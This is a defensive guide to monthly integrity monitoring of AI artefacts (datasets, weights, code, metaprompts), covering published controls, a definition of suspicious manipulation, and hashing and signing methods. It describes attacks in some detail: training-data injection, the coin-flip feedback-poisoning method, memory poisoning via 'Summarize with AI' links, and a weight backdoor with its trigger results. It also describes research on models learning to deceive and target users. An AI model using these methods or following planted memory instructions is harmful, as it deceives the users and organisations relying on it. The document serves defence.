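# Monthly monitoring of AI datasets, models, code and metaprompts for suspicious manipulation

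## What is monitored, and why organisations are asked to do it

Monthly monitoring for suspicious manipulation is a security control, a safeguard that an organisation adopts deliberately and can show to an auditor. At least once a month, an organisation that runs AI systems checks whether anyone has changed its datasets, models, code or configurations in a way that could weaken their security. System administrators have long done similar checks, comparing the files on a server with a known good copy to find out whether an intruder has replaced any. This is harder with AI systems, because much of their behaviour comes from data and from learned numbers that nobody can read the way a programmer reads code.

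### The four kinds of artefact

An artefact is any stored thing that shapes what an AI system does: a dataset, a model file, code or a configuration.

Datasets shape a system mostly through training. A model is a large mathematical function, and its weights are the numbers inside it that determine which output follows from which input. A large language model has billions of them. Training sets the weights by running examples through the model one after another and adjusting the weights slightly each time, so that the output moves closer to the desired one. Fine-tuning is a shorter, later round of training on a smaller set of examples, which adapts a finished model to a particular job. Anyone who can add examples to either set therefore has some influence over the final weights.

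A dataset can also change a model's behaviour without any training. Many assistants have a retrieval store, a collection of documents that the software searches whenever a question arrives. The software adds the best matches to the model's input, and the model draws on them in its answer. *Development-time threats*, a chapter of the AI Exchange guide from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), recommends the same protections for a retrieval store as for training data, since both control what the model does. The retrieval store is arguably more exposed, because a false document in it can affect the next answer, whereas a false training record has no effect until somebody trains a model on it.

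In practice, a model consists of the file that holds its weights and several others. OWASP lists tokenisers (which cut text into the units a model works on), vocabulary files, configuration files and the code that runs the model, and warns that a change to any of them can alter or degrade the model's behaviour.

Code includes the scripts that prepare data and train the model, the application around the model, and plugins. A plugin is code that lets a model read from or act on another system, for instance to look up an order or send an email. Plugins matter most in agents. *COSAiS Use Cases*, a page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes AI agent systems as able to make decisions and take actions towards complex goals with limited human supervision. If someone alters a plugin that an agent uses, the agent can make a wrong payment or delete a file, as well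 as give a wrong answer.

Configurations are the settings that determine which version of the model to load, which plugins to switch on, what each plugin may access, and how strict the content filters are. They include the metaprompt, often called the system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions an operator gives a language model before any user input, usually in plain prose. A metaprompt is easier to change than a model's weights because it takes only a text editor and permission to save, rather than computing power and some skill.

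### An example system

A hypothetical company assistant illustrates the differences. The company's engineers built it by fine-tuning an open-weight model (one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download) on 1,000,000 records of past questions and approved answers. The assistant also has a retrieval store of company documents, twelve plugins, and six metaprompts, one for each department that uses it.

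| Kind of artefact | In the example assistant | What one hostile change could do |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 1,000,000 fine-tuning records; the retrieval store | Give the next version of the model a harmful habit, or put a fraudster's bank details into today's answers |
| Model | The fine-tuned weights and the files that load with them | Put a different model behind the approved name |
| Code | Twelve plugins, the application, the training scripts | Copy staff emails to an outside address |
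| Configuration | Six metaprompts; settings for permissions, filters and model version | Delete the instruction to refuse requests for salary data |

Checking for manipulation involves several quite different jobs, and a method that suits one may be useless for another. The artefacts differ in size: a careful person can read six metaprompts in a morning, but nobody is going to read a million records every month. They also differ in how often they change for legitimate reasons. Staff edit the documents in the retrieval store all day, so an unexplained change to one document is routine. An unexplained change to the weights is alarming in itself, because they should stay exactly as they are until the engineers fine-tune again.

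### Integrity as a security property

Security practitioners usually sort their aims into confidentiality (keeping secrets), integrity (keeping data and systems authentic and uncorrupted) and availability (keeping systems running). Monitoring for manipulation protects integrity. A thief who copies the assistant's weights breaches confidentiality but leaves the assistant as trustworthy as before. An outage breaches availability, and staff complain within minutes. When someone tampers with a fine-tuning record, the assistant keeps running and no secrets leak, so nothing prompts anyone to look, which is the basic reason to schedule checks.

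In *AI Integrity*, a policy report addressed to the US government, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue that integrity gets less attention than it needs, and less than availability or confidentiality. They define AI integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise a system's outputs or behaviour. They argue that companies largely protect availability without outside pressure, because they lose revenue and customers during an outage. Confidentiality has at least a published starting point in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organisation RAND that provides a threat model and a defensive framework, although companies have only partly implemented it. Banerjee and Aarne find no equivalent framework for integrity that maps the threats, defines levels of security and gives concrete instructions. They grant that companies also have reputational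 reasons to avoid integrity failures, but don't think those reasons have produced the necessary work.

Their explanation of why the problem is hard matters more for monthly monitoring than the ranking does. In conventional software, developers write explicit instructions, and security tools can flag a modified line. A language model's behaviour instead comes from training on a very large dataset. An attacker who poisons that dataset, by adding examples meant to change what the system does, may leave no obvious trace in the finished model because the effect is spread through the learned weights.

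Banerjee and Aarne also report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, acting alone, placed malicious text in public code repositories that went into the training of DeepSeek R1. They say the text later allowed users to get past the model's safety limits. R1 is an open-weight model, like the one the example company started from, so a company could inherit this kind of manipulation as soon as it downloads its model.

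This argument should be applied with caution, because it rests on the absence of a framework and not on measurements of what companies spend or do. Banerjee and Aarne also limit their policy proposals to frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and explicitly decline to extend the same requirements to cheaper or less capable ones. An internal assistant built on a downloaded model is therefore probably outside their scope. The mechanism they describe still applies to it, because fine-tuning on a million company records shapes weights in the same way as training on a large part of the internet. It is less clear whether the same attackers are relevant. Their threat model includes nation-states, insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorist groups, and an ordinary company has most reason to plan for insiders.

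### What published guidance asks for

The most general text is SI-7, "Software, Firmware, and Information Integrity", in NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls. *System and Information Integrity (SI)*, from FedRAMP, the US government programme that authorises cloud services for federal agencies, reproduces the current wording. Under SI-7, an organisation uses integrity verification tools to detect unauthorised changes to software, firmware and information, and acts when it detects one. The organisation specifies which items to check and which actions to take. Optional enhancements include checks at startup or other chosen moments, automatic notice to named people, automatic shutdown or restart after a failed check, cryptographic detection, and a link to incident response.

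SI-7 doesn't mention AI. The word "information" is broad enough to include a fine-tuning record, a weights file or a metaprompt, but the example company could still satisfy the wording of SI-7 by filling in the blank with only its servers' operating-system files, checking those, and never checking a metaprompt.

OWASP's guidance on development security calls for "logging and monitoring to detect suspicious manipulation of data", and gives activity outside office hours as an example. It lists the assets that need integrity checks: training, test and validation data, models and their parameters, source code, and binaries (programs in the form that a machine runs). The checks apply when engineers build the system, deploy it, or take in components from suppliers. System prompts also count as assets to protect because they determine the model's behaviour. For agents, OWASP recommends keeping prompts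 and configuration files under version control, restricting access to them, comparing them with approved versions while the system runs, and having different people write, review and deploy them.

ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security, doesn't explicitly cover development environments, but OWASP thinks it works for them if the organisation takes the relevant assets and threats into account. Someone therefore has to add the datasets and model parameters to the list of assets. Otherwise, a company may be certified and run an orderly security programme that doesn't cover its training data.

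The cloud security benchmark from Microsoft, written for customers of its Azure cloud, divides the work differently. Four of its AI controls bear on manipulation:

- AI-1 restricts deployment to approved models. It calls for a central registry of models, verification of each model by its hash (a short value computed from a file, which changes when the file does), scans for backdoors, and a log of every approval and deployment.
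- AI-3 covers metaprompts, and includes keeping them in version-controlled repositories with a record of what changed and why.
- AI-4 limits each plugin to a written list of permitted actions, with a security review before the company connects it and reassessment afterwards.
- AI-6 covers monitoring of the running system, including unusual outputs, calls to plugins and access to sensitive data.

AI-1 mainly screens models before they are deployed. Microsoft describes how a customer can set an Azure policy to "Deny", so that the platform refuses to deploy any model outside the approved list. This does much less about an artefact that someone edits after it has passed inspection, which is the case periodic monitoring exists for. Microsoft also maps its controls to the NIST catalogue, and none of these four maps to SI-7; AI-1, for example, maps to controls on system acquisition and development.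 A company that works through the benchmark control by control could finish without ever considering how SI-7 applies to its AI artefacts.

### NIST's overlays for AI

NIST is developing overlays that should eventually connect its general catalogue of controls, SP 800-53, to AI. An overlay is a selection of controls from the catalogue, adapted to a particular technology or setting, with blanks filled in and guidance added where the original is too general. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026) proposes overlays for five cases: generative assistants, predictive systems, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The components covered include training and test data, model weights and configuration settings.

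The project began in 2025 as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). On 20 October 2026 NIST renamed it Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) to comply with an executive order of 29 September that directs federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that the order defines the new term as covering the same technologies as the existing statutory definition of AI, and that agencies need not revise older documents. The term therefore includes a program that sorts job applications. Readers will see both names for some time. The "SI" in SI-7 stands for System and Information Integrity and is unrelated to the order.

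The schedule has slipped. NIST aimed to publish a draft for comment early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025, but in January 2026 it circulated an annotated outline instead. The outline, NIST (2026), lists five planned reports: IR 8605 for the overview and method, 8605A for predictive AI, 8605B for generative AI, 8605C for developers and 8605D for agents. The first two were due as public drafts by the third quarter of the fiscal year, which ended in June 2026, and the whole series is due in final form in 2027, "pending available resources". As of its October update, the project page still had only the concept paper and the January outline. NIST's *News & Updates* also lists no overlay draft among its announcements from 25 June to 22 October 2026.

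The outline does show where NIST is heading. Its notes on CM-2, the control for baseline configurations, add data and pipeline configurations and the model's configuration files to the approved baseline. The notes on CM-4, which covers analysing the impact of changes, warn that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a predictive model's behaviour. SI-7 and its enhancement on automatic response are on a list of further controls proposed for inclusion, but NIST has not yet written the notes explaining how to apply either to a dataset or a set of weights.

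All of this concerns predictive AI, with worked cases in machine maintenance and recruitment. The example assistant generates text and acts through plugins, so it would come under 8605B and 8605D, which have no outline yet. The predictive AI outline also assumes that an organisation already has NIST's moderate-impact set of controls in place, which many private companies do not.

### What is binding and what is advice

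A control in a catalogue becomes an obligation when a law, a contract or an authorisation scheme adopts it. FedRAMP, for example, requires cloud providers to meet SI-7 for Class C and Class D authorisations, but not for Class B. Only Class D requires an automatic response to a failed check. FedRAMP does not set values for the blanks in SI-7, so the choice of what to check remains open.

The other documents are advisory. NIST says that "organizations are not required to use" its overlays. Microsoft rates each of the four controls above "Must have", but that is a vendor's judgement and has no legal force. OWASP's guide is also voluntary. None of these documents requires the example company, which runs its assistant for its own staff, to monitor its artefacts. It would have to do so if it sold the assistant as a cloud service to a federal agency under one of the stricter FedRAMP classes, or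 if a contract with a customer or insurer required it.

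## When a change counts as suspicious manipulation

Most changes to the example assistant are legitimate, so whoever does the monthly check needs a rule for picking out the few worth worrying about. The published definitions don't quite supply one. NIST's glossary of security terms defines *tampering* as an intentional but unauthorised act that modifies a system, its components, its intended behaviour or its data. An investigation might eventually establish all of that, but when a line disappears from a metaprompt, the monitor can see only the deletion, and perhaps whose account made it, and has to guess why. OWASP counts both "unauthorized modifications and mistakes" as tampering, which avoids the guess but includes many harmless slips.

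A workable definition can rest on two questions that a monitor can usually answer from the records and the artefact itself:

- **Route:** did the change take the authorised route?
- **Effect:** could the change weaken the system's security or reliability?

A change is suspicious when it missed the authorised route and could weaken the system. "Suspicious" means only that somebody should investigate.

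The authorised route is the procedure the organisation has set for changing that artefact. For a metaprompt, one person might draft the change, a second review it and a third deploy it, leaving a change record that shows who changed what, when, why and with whose approval. The monitor compares the current file with its baseline (the approved version, saved for comparison) and checks that a change record accounts for each difference. If an engineer gets approval to correct a phone number and deletes a refusal instruction in the same edit, the deletion has not followed the authorised route, even though the file has a change record for that day.

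The effect question concerns what a change could do, whether or not it has caused harm yet. For example, deleting an instruction to refuse requests for salary data weakens security even if no one has asked about salaries since. Nobody can assess model weights by reading them, so it is sensible to assume that an unexplained difference could do harm until testing suggests otherwise.

| | Could weaken security or reliability | No plausible harm |
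|---|---|---|
| **Took the authorised route** | Approved risk, such as a reviewed change that lets the email plugin write to outside addresses. Ask the approver to confirm that they understood the effect, and reopen the review if they did not. | Routine change, such as a reviewed spelling correction. Make the new version the baseline. |
| **Missed the authorised route** | Suspicious manipulation, such as a deleted refusal instruction with no change record. Preserve the evidence, restore the baseline and investigate. | Procedural breach, such as a spelling correction made directly on the live system. Find out who did it, send the change through review and keep a count. |

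Procedural breaches should count because an attacker's edit stands out only if other edits leave a record. If half of a company's changes bypass review, the monitor can infer almost nothing from a missing change record.

### Drift, honest error and passing prompt injection

Drift is change in a system's inputs or performance that nobody intended as an attack. For example, if the company merges with a rival, staff may start asking about products that the fine-tuning records never mention, and the assistant's answers get worse even though every stored file still matches its baseline. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI and other agencies in four countries, gives the rule of thumb that slow, gradual change is more likely to be drift and abrupt, dramatic change is more likely to be an attack. This is a hint at best, because a patient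 attacker can go slowly, and one of the causes of drift in the same guidance, a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres, could happen overnight. Comparing artefacts with their baselines gives better evidence. If they all match, the cause probably lies in the inputs, or in something the company never put under a baseline.

Honest error is harder to separate, because it can leave the same file behind as an attack. An engineer who pastes in an old metaprompt may delete the same salary instruction that an attacker would remove on purpose. The definition treats the two alike at first, which seems right, since the company needs to restore the instruction in either case and can investigate the motive afterwards. The distinction still matters for deciding who should handle the problem. OWASP places false data that entered a training set by accident outside the scope of security, even though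 it can have the same effect on the model as false data planted deliberately.

Harmful behaviour also does not prove that there was an attacker. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes simulations in which models trained to win positive feedback from users learned harmful ways of getting it, although nobody had tampered with them. Some learned to target particular users while behaving normally with the vast majority.

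Prompt injection is text in a model's input that the model wrongly follows as an instruction, such as a hidden instruction in a web page to forward the user's email. If the text affects only that conversation, no dataset, model, code or configuration changes, so a monthly comparison can't detect the attack. The damage may still be serious, so the company needs to catch such attacks as they happen. But if the injected text gets the assistant to save something for later use, an artefact has changed and the definition applies.

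### Sabotage and subversion

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on a model's integrity into sabotage, which degrades the model, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. A saboteur might make the model less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run. Subversion can be as crude as a steady political slant. It can also be a backdoor, where harmful behaviour appears only when a particular trigger is present, or what they call a secret loyalty, where the model schemes for the attacker without needing a trigger. They judged that models at the time were not yet capable of secret loyalties but might be soon.

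Sabotage is easier to notice than a backdoor because it makes the model worse in ordinary use. If the assistant gets worse at answering questions, staff complain and test scores fall. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of an attacker who adds random noise to a model's weights. Developers routinely save copies of a model during training and log its error at each point, so a sudden increase stands out. A backdoor affects only answers to questions that contain its trigger, so the company could ask a backdoored assistant a thousand normal questions and get good answers to all of them.

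The deciding factor is whether the effect appears on ordinary inputs, whatever the attacker wanted. A steady political slant is subversion, yet Banerjee and Aarne consider it straightforward to detect because an evaluator only has to ask political questions repeatedly. OWASP calls poisoning "sabotage" when it produces unwanted results for regular inputs, and a backdoor when it responds only to specific ones. If a fraudster poisoned the training data so that his bank details appeared in every answer about invoices, OWASP would call this sabotage, while Banerjee and Aarne would call it subversion.

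They concede that attackers are unlikely to put substantial resources into sabotage at current levels of AI capability. A resentful employee might still attempt it, but a company that relies on performance figures may find it easiest to detect attacks that are among the less likely ones.

### Engineers and suppliers

An authorised engineer who skips review is a fairly easy case. The company authorised the person and not the change, so the change missed the route, and its possible effect determines whether it is a procedural breach or suspicious manipulation. Good intentions make no difference at this stage. (The changes to the metaprompt of xAI's chatbot Grok, which come up under "Checking metaprompts and other configurations", are a public example.)

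Changes by senior staff are harder to judge because, as Banerjee and Aarne note, executives can often override security controls, justify unusual access as a business need, and influence the review itself. A chief technology officer who approves her own edit has formally followed the route. The company can prevent this by ruling that nobody may approve their own change, whatever their rank, and by treating every override as a change that did not follow the route. The NSA also advises that whoever revises a dataset should sign the revision cryptographically, which makes it harder to use a shared account to conceal who made it.

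Now suppose the company had rented a hosted model, one that runs on the supplier's computers, and the supplier replaced it one night without telling anybody. The supplier may have reviewed the change impeccably. The company has no change record, and it tested only the old model. OWASP lists silent model updates among the changes that customers have to manage. The definition gives contradictory answers here until someone settles whose route counts, and it has to be the route of the organisation that relies on the model, because the monitor can't inspect the supplier's approvals. An unannounced update is then suspicious until the supplier explains it or the company's own tests come out well. Most of these alerts will probably end with a dull email from the supplier, and a contract that requires notice would prevent many of them. (How a customer can detect such an update is a matter for "Checking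 models".)

### False feedback from users

Some developers periodically retrain their models on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat et al., 2025) showed how a single ordinary user might exploit this. Users control their prompts and ratings but can't write the model's answers, so the attacker has to get the model to produce the falsehood itself. In the experiments, the attacker tells the model to flip a coin and reply with a false sentence on one side and a true one on the other, then gives a thumbs-up whenever the false sentence comes up.

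The coin flip matters because training on a vote changes a model most when the model could have given either response. A model that always gave the false sentence on request would learn little from the approval. The attacker can also end the prompt with the target question, for example "What is a wag?", where a wag is an invented animal. This teaches the model to associate the false answer with the question, so it tends to give that answer later when nobody mentions a coin.

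Hillel and colleagues simulated a feedback log of 2,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned, and used it to train an open model with seven billion weights. The model chose the false claim about wags in 5% of two-choice questions before the attack and 51% afterwards, or 65% when the attacker had added the target question. In a similar test with false financial news, the model gave the false answer 34% of the time with no poisoning and 73% after training on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 10,000 clean ones. Feedback from honest users therefore doesn't automatically cancel out feedback from a dishonest one. Scores on a general benchmark hardly moved, so performance monitoring would have missed the attack.

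The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. Asked openly about invented animals or financial news, the model generally went back to what it had known before. Even after training on 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, it gave the false answer in only 16% of attempts. The attack worked better with insecure code. After the standard attack, 60% of the model's answers to open-ended coding tasks contained the security flaw that the attacker had voted for. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to push a model towards something it already knows how to do than to replace a fact. They trained small open models, and commercial suppliers may have filters that would stop some of these attacks.

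This is a problem for the definition because every step is authorised. The user presses a button that the developer provided, the software collects the rating as designed, and the engineers retrain on schedule with full approval, but nobody has approved the ratings themselves. OWASP describes the same weakness in systems that learn from product reviews, where an attacker can create fake accounts to promote a product. The NSA advises verifying and validating the model each time new user feedback goes into it, and holding that feedback to the same security standards as training data. Under that rule, each batch of ratings counts as a separate change that someone must examine and approve before training.

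### Poisoned memory

Many assistants now have a memory, which is also an artefact because the software saves facts and preferences in one conversation and supplies them to the model in later ones.

In February, Microsoft (2026) reported that businesses were trying to plant advertising in the memory of AI assistants. Its security researchers reviewed AI-related links that appeared in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts meant to influence an assistant's memory. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services. They were usually delivered through a "Summarize with AI" button on a web page. Clicking the button opens the user's own assistant with a prompt already filled in, which asks for a summary and tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Every case involved a real business, including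 one security vendor. Free tools for making the buttons were already available.

These figures count attempts, and Microsoft does not say how many of the prompts changed an assistant's memory. It notes that their effect varied between assistants and over time. The figures also cover only links in email, although people can encounter the same buttons while browsing.

Other research suggests that such attempts can work. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that malicious outside content could get ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to save invented memories about a user, which an assistant can still use after the content is gone. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, measured saving and later use separately, with 3,240 test cases on two agent systems. OpenClaw saved the attacker's instruction in 34% of cases on average, and Hermes in 67%. Of the saved instructions,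 17% affected a later session in OpenClaw and 65% did in Hermes. Both systems ran on the same model, and the gap between them comes largely from their design, though the percentages might differ with another model. Hermes saves more freely and copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw retrieves a memory only when the agent searches for it. An outsider who gets one sentence into Hermes's memory has therefore in effect edited the metaprompt, and a company that compared only the metaprompt file with its baseline would miss the change.

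The route question fails here, much as it does with feedback, because the assistant's own software writes the entry, using a permission that it needs for its normal work. In *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for these attacks, the attacker never touches the system prompt, the user's requests or the memory software. The text need not look hostile either. One example from Dash and colleagues is a network document that describes re-entering credentials at a certain address as standard procedure for staying on the wifi, which an agent may save as company policy. They also tested four existing prompt-injection detectors. The one that caught the most attacks found 84% of those with recognisable signs, such as an explicit command to remember something, but under 43% of those that read like legitimate content.

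They recommend defining what the agent may store, recording where each entry came from, and checking entries after the agent has written them. The monitor currently has no record of origin. With one, it could check whether an instruction came from a source entitled to instruct the assistant, such as the user, rather than from a web page. Microsoft's buttons would partly defeat this check, because the link puts its prompt into the user's own input box and a simple record would name the user as the source. A rule about content seems more promising in that case. A company assistant has little reason to save an instruction to trust a particular vendor, whoever appears to have given it, so the software could refuse to save it or ask the user to confirm.

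### A stricter route question

The definition does not cover data that someone poisoned before the company approved it (see "Checking datasets"), because the data has not changed since approval. The baseline already contains the poisoned data, so no later comparison with it will reveal the problem. The company can cover this case by treating the first acceptance of any artefact as a change that needs its own examination.

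When manipulation comes through feedback, memory or data poisoned in advance, someone has approved a channel or a file without knowing what was in it. The route question therefore needs stricter wording: did someone with the authority to decide approve this content, knowing where it came from? An unexamined batch of ratings fails that test, and so does a memory entry that came from a web page.

The stricter question takes more work to answer. No one can personally approve every memory entry or every edit to a retrieval store, so for artefacts that change all day, software has to check each change against a written rule about permitted sources and content. That rule is itself a configuration that needs a baseline, because an attacker who loosens it can get any other change approved. Even then, an approver may examine a dataset carefully, know exactly where it came from, and still miss poisoned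 data.

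## What a comparison with an approved version proves

The monitor has to find a change before anyone can ask how it happened or what it could do. For anything much larger than a metaprompt, that means comparing the hash of the current version with the hash of its baseline.

### The steps of the check

For the example company, one round of the check would go like this:

1. List every artefact that shapes the assistant, down to the tokeniser and the permissions file.
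2. Compute a hash of each approved version.
3. Write the names and hashes into a single file, the manifest, and sign it.
4. Store the signed manifest where the people who edit the artefacts cannot alter it.
5. A month later, hash the artefacts again, reading the copies that the live system uses.
6. Compare the two sets of hashes, and look for missing and extra files as well as changed ones.
7. Match each difference to a change record.

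Extra files matter because an attacker can add a thirteenth plugin to an approved set of twelve without changing the others, and every hash on the manifest will still match.

Matching differences to change records works best if each record contains the hash of the version that the reviewer approved. If an engineer corrects a phone number and also deletes a refusal instruction, but shows the reviewer only the new number, the hash in the record won't match the hash of the live file, so the monitor knows that something else was changed. If the record contained only a date and a name, the monitor would have to read both versions to find that out.

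For the retrieval store, the baseline goes out of date within minutes unless software updates it after every approved edit.

### Hashes and hash trees

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice for models, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. The same file always gives the same value, and the slightest change gives a completely different one. For example, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. There are about 10^77 possible values, so an altered file has a negligible chance of matching by accident.

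A good hash function makes it infeasible for an attacker to construct a different file with the same hash as an approved one. It also makes it infeasible to construct any two files that share a hash, which is a stricter requirement. The second property matters when the attacker supplies the file, because he could otherwise submit a harmless version for approval and later replace it with a harmful one that has the same hash. Researchers have constructed pairs of files with the same hash for the older functions MD5 and SHA-1, so a manifest shouldn't rely on either.

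A changed hash doesn't show how much has changed, or where. Adding a comma can alter the hash as much as replacing the whole file. For a large collection, a hash tree (also called a Merkle tree) helps to locate the change. Software hashes each file, combines the hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing on the results until a single value, the root, remains.

Suppose a hash tree covers eight configuration files: the six metaprompts, a permissions file and a file of filter settings. A real tree computes each parent by joining two hashes and applying SHA-256 to the result. To keep the arithmetic small, this example uses two-digit hashes, and each parent is the remainder when 3 × left + 5 × right is divided by 97. Unlike SHA-256, this rule would be easy to cheat. The first two files have the hashes 12 and 47, which give 36 + 235 = 271, so their parent is the remainder, 77.

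| Level | Approved version | One month later |
|---|---|---|
| Files 1 to 8 | 12, 47, 33, 80, 25, 61, 18, 70 | 12, 47, 33, 80, 25, **40**, 18, 70 |
| Pairs | 77, 14, 89, 16 | 77, 14, **81**, 16 |
| Fours | 10, 56 | 10, **32** |
| Root | 19 | **93** |

The monitor starts at the root, where the hash has changed from 19 to 93, so at least one file differs. One level down, each hash covers four files. The first is still 10, so files 1 to 4 are unchanged, but the second has changed from 56 to 32. Below that second hash, the hash for files 7 and 8 is still 16, while the hash for files 5 and 6 has changed from 89 to 81. File 5 still has the hash 25, so the changed file is number 6.

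With eight files, searching the tree is hardly faster than reading down a list. With the company's 1,000,000 fine-tuning records, the tree has 20 levels above the records, and the monitor can find one altered record with about 40 comparisons after the root. The software still has to read and hash all the records to build the current tree. The company needs less protected storage, because only the approved root needs protection. Anyone can recompute the rest of the approved tree and check that it leads to that root. Approved edits also take less computation, since a change to one record alters only the 20 values above it. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) uses hash trees so that, after fine-tuning, only the parts of a model that changed need to be re-checked.

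Hashing time isn't much of an obstacle for a company that checks one model a month. Spoczynski and Melara of Intel say that hashing a 100 GB model on an ordinary processor takes several minutes. They consider this a serious bottleneck for operators who verify dozens of model variants a day. *Sentry* (2025) reports that moving the work to graphics processors makes it several orders of magnitude faster.

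### Signatures and tamper-evident logs

An attacker who can replace a weights file may also be able to replace the manifest, which lists the file hashes. Digital signatures address this with two mathematically linked keys, one that the signer keeps private and one that the signer publishes. A program computes the signature from the manifest and the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits that exact manifest. The attacker can still edit the manifest, but cannot make a signature that fits the edited version without the private key.

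A valid signature proves only that somebody with a particular key signed the file, so the checker has to specify whose signature to expect. IBM, which signs its Granite models, has users enter the expected signer's email address when they verify a download. If a checker accepted any valid signature, an attacker could alter the model, sign it with their own key, and pass the check.

Old manifests are another problem, because their signatures remain valid. Someone could restore last year's model, with a flaw that the engineers have since fixed, together with its genuine manifest. The company therefore needs a reliable record of which manifest is current, which a tamper-evident log can provide. In the simplest kind, each entry includes the hash of the previous entry. If someone alters entry 40, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 41.

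A person who controls the whole log could hide the alteration by recomputing every entry from 41 onwards. Detecting this depends on other people holding copies of the log's latest hash. If an auditor receives that hash every week, the auditor can tell whether anyone has since rewritten the entries it covers or deleted them from the end of the log. This protects entries from later alteration but does not ensure that they were true when written, so an engineer can still enter a false reason in a change record.

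### How developers sign models

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has published a standard format for signing models. The signature file lists every file in a model with its hash, and a single signature covers the whole list (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). The list can include weights, configuration files, tokenisers and datasets. A company can sign with its own keys or certificates, or use Sigstore, a free service that links a signature to an identity such as an email address and records it in a public log.

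The Coalition for Secure AI, another industry group, argues in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) for signing the whole list at once, because separate signatures complicate verification and could let the files become mismatched. An attacker could then combine genuine weights with a genuine but outdated configuration file, each properly signed. The Coalition also wants developers to sign as early as possible, since an insider could tamper with a model between the end of training and its publication. It wants users to verify the model immediately before loading it.

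Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes storing the signature as a separate file alongside the model's other files. This simplifies distribution, but the example company should keep its own copy of the manifest elsewhere, because anyone who can replace the model can also delete or replace the signature file next to it.

HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the specification, reports that NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting it. Their signatures would help the example company only when it downloads a model. Fine-tuning produces new weights that no supplier has signed, so the company has to sign those itself.

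Verification tools also let users exclude items from the check. IBM's instructions exclude two items that belong to the version-control software, which is sensible because they don't affect the model. But the tools won't report changes to anything excluded, so the list of exclusions needs a baseline too.

### TAIBOM and other component records

A manifest establishes which files the company approved, but not how they were made. A software bill of materials lists the components of a program, and several groups are extending the idea to AI. *TAIBOM*, short for Trusted AI Bill of Materials (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025), proposes signed records for training data, training code, weights, configuration and the code that runs the model, with links between them. An investigator could follow the links from a set of weights back to the exact datasets and scripts that produced it.

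TAIBOM has a released toolkit, but its evaluation only compares its features with those of three existing ways of documenting AI systems. The comparison covers four situations: declaring training data, assessing data for poisoning, detecting tampering, and tracing the effects of a known software vulnerability. TAIBOM comes out ahead in all four. The evaluation reports no experiment in which somebody altered an artefact to see whether TAIBOM detected it, so the claims about tampering rest on the design. The design is reasonable, since hashes and signatures are well understood, but the comparison can't show how often it would fail in practice or how much work it would take to run.

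TAIBOM would detect a change made to a dataset after somebody signed it, but not poison that was already there. If somebody later found the poison by other means, TAIBOM's links between datasets and models would show which models had been trained on that dataset.

Safronov and colleagues say that "trusted" in their sense does not mean secure, because everything depends on the data providers and signers being trustworthy. They leave the question of how to withdraw signatures from a component later found to be compromised for future work. They consider signing petabytes of data impractical and suggest signing hashes of a sample instead. Sampling weakens the check considerably. Checking a random 1% of a million records gives a 1% chance of catching a single altered record, and about a 63% chance of catching at least one of a hundred.

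A bill of materials for an AI model is harder to check than one for ordinary software. If a developer claims to have built a program from certain source code, a sceptic can sometimes rebuild it and compare hashes. The Future of Life Institute's *Verifiable Training of AI Models* explains that this doesn't work for a model, because training is expensive and does not give exactly the same weights twice. The record's reliability therefore depends on whoever or whatever observed the training.

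*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype in which the training platform is the observer. Users submit data, a model and settings but can't run their own code, and the platform trains the model, hashes everything and signs the record. This added less than 0.4 seconds on average to jobs that lasted between 13 and 231 seconds. The jobs were small and ran on one computer, so the figure is weak evidence about large models. Vandendriessche and colleagues claim that the platform reliably detects unauthorised modifications, but their security evaluation describes types of attack and countermeasures without reporting any number of trials. The design also limits flexibility, as the prototype supports only a few standard kinds of training.

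### A test on a backdoored model

There is at least one direct test on a large model. *BadEngram* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) planted a backdoor in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters. The model has an internal memory, a large table of learned values that it looks up and adds to its calculations as it processes text. The attack changed six tensors (blocks of weights) that control how the looked-up values enter the calculation. Together, these tensors hold 0.019% of the model's parameters. The attack left the table and the main body of the model unchanged.

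They trained two backdoored versions, one for each of two standard sets of harmful requests. The versions gave harmful answers to 47.8% and 64.0% of requests when the trigger phrase was present, and to 0.9% and 0% when it was absent. One version answered 84 of 100 ordinary factual questions correctly, against 87 for the original. A behavioural check runs fixed test inputs and compares the outputs with those of the approved version. It would probably have missed that version's backdoor, as it would any backdoor whose trigger is not among the test inputs.

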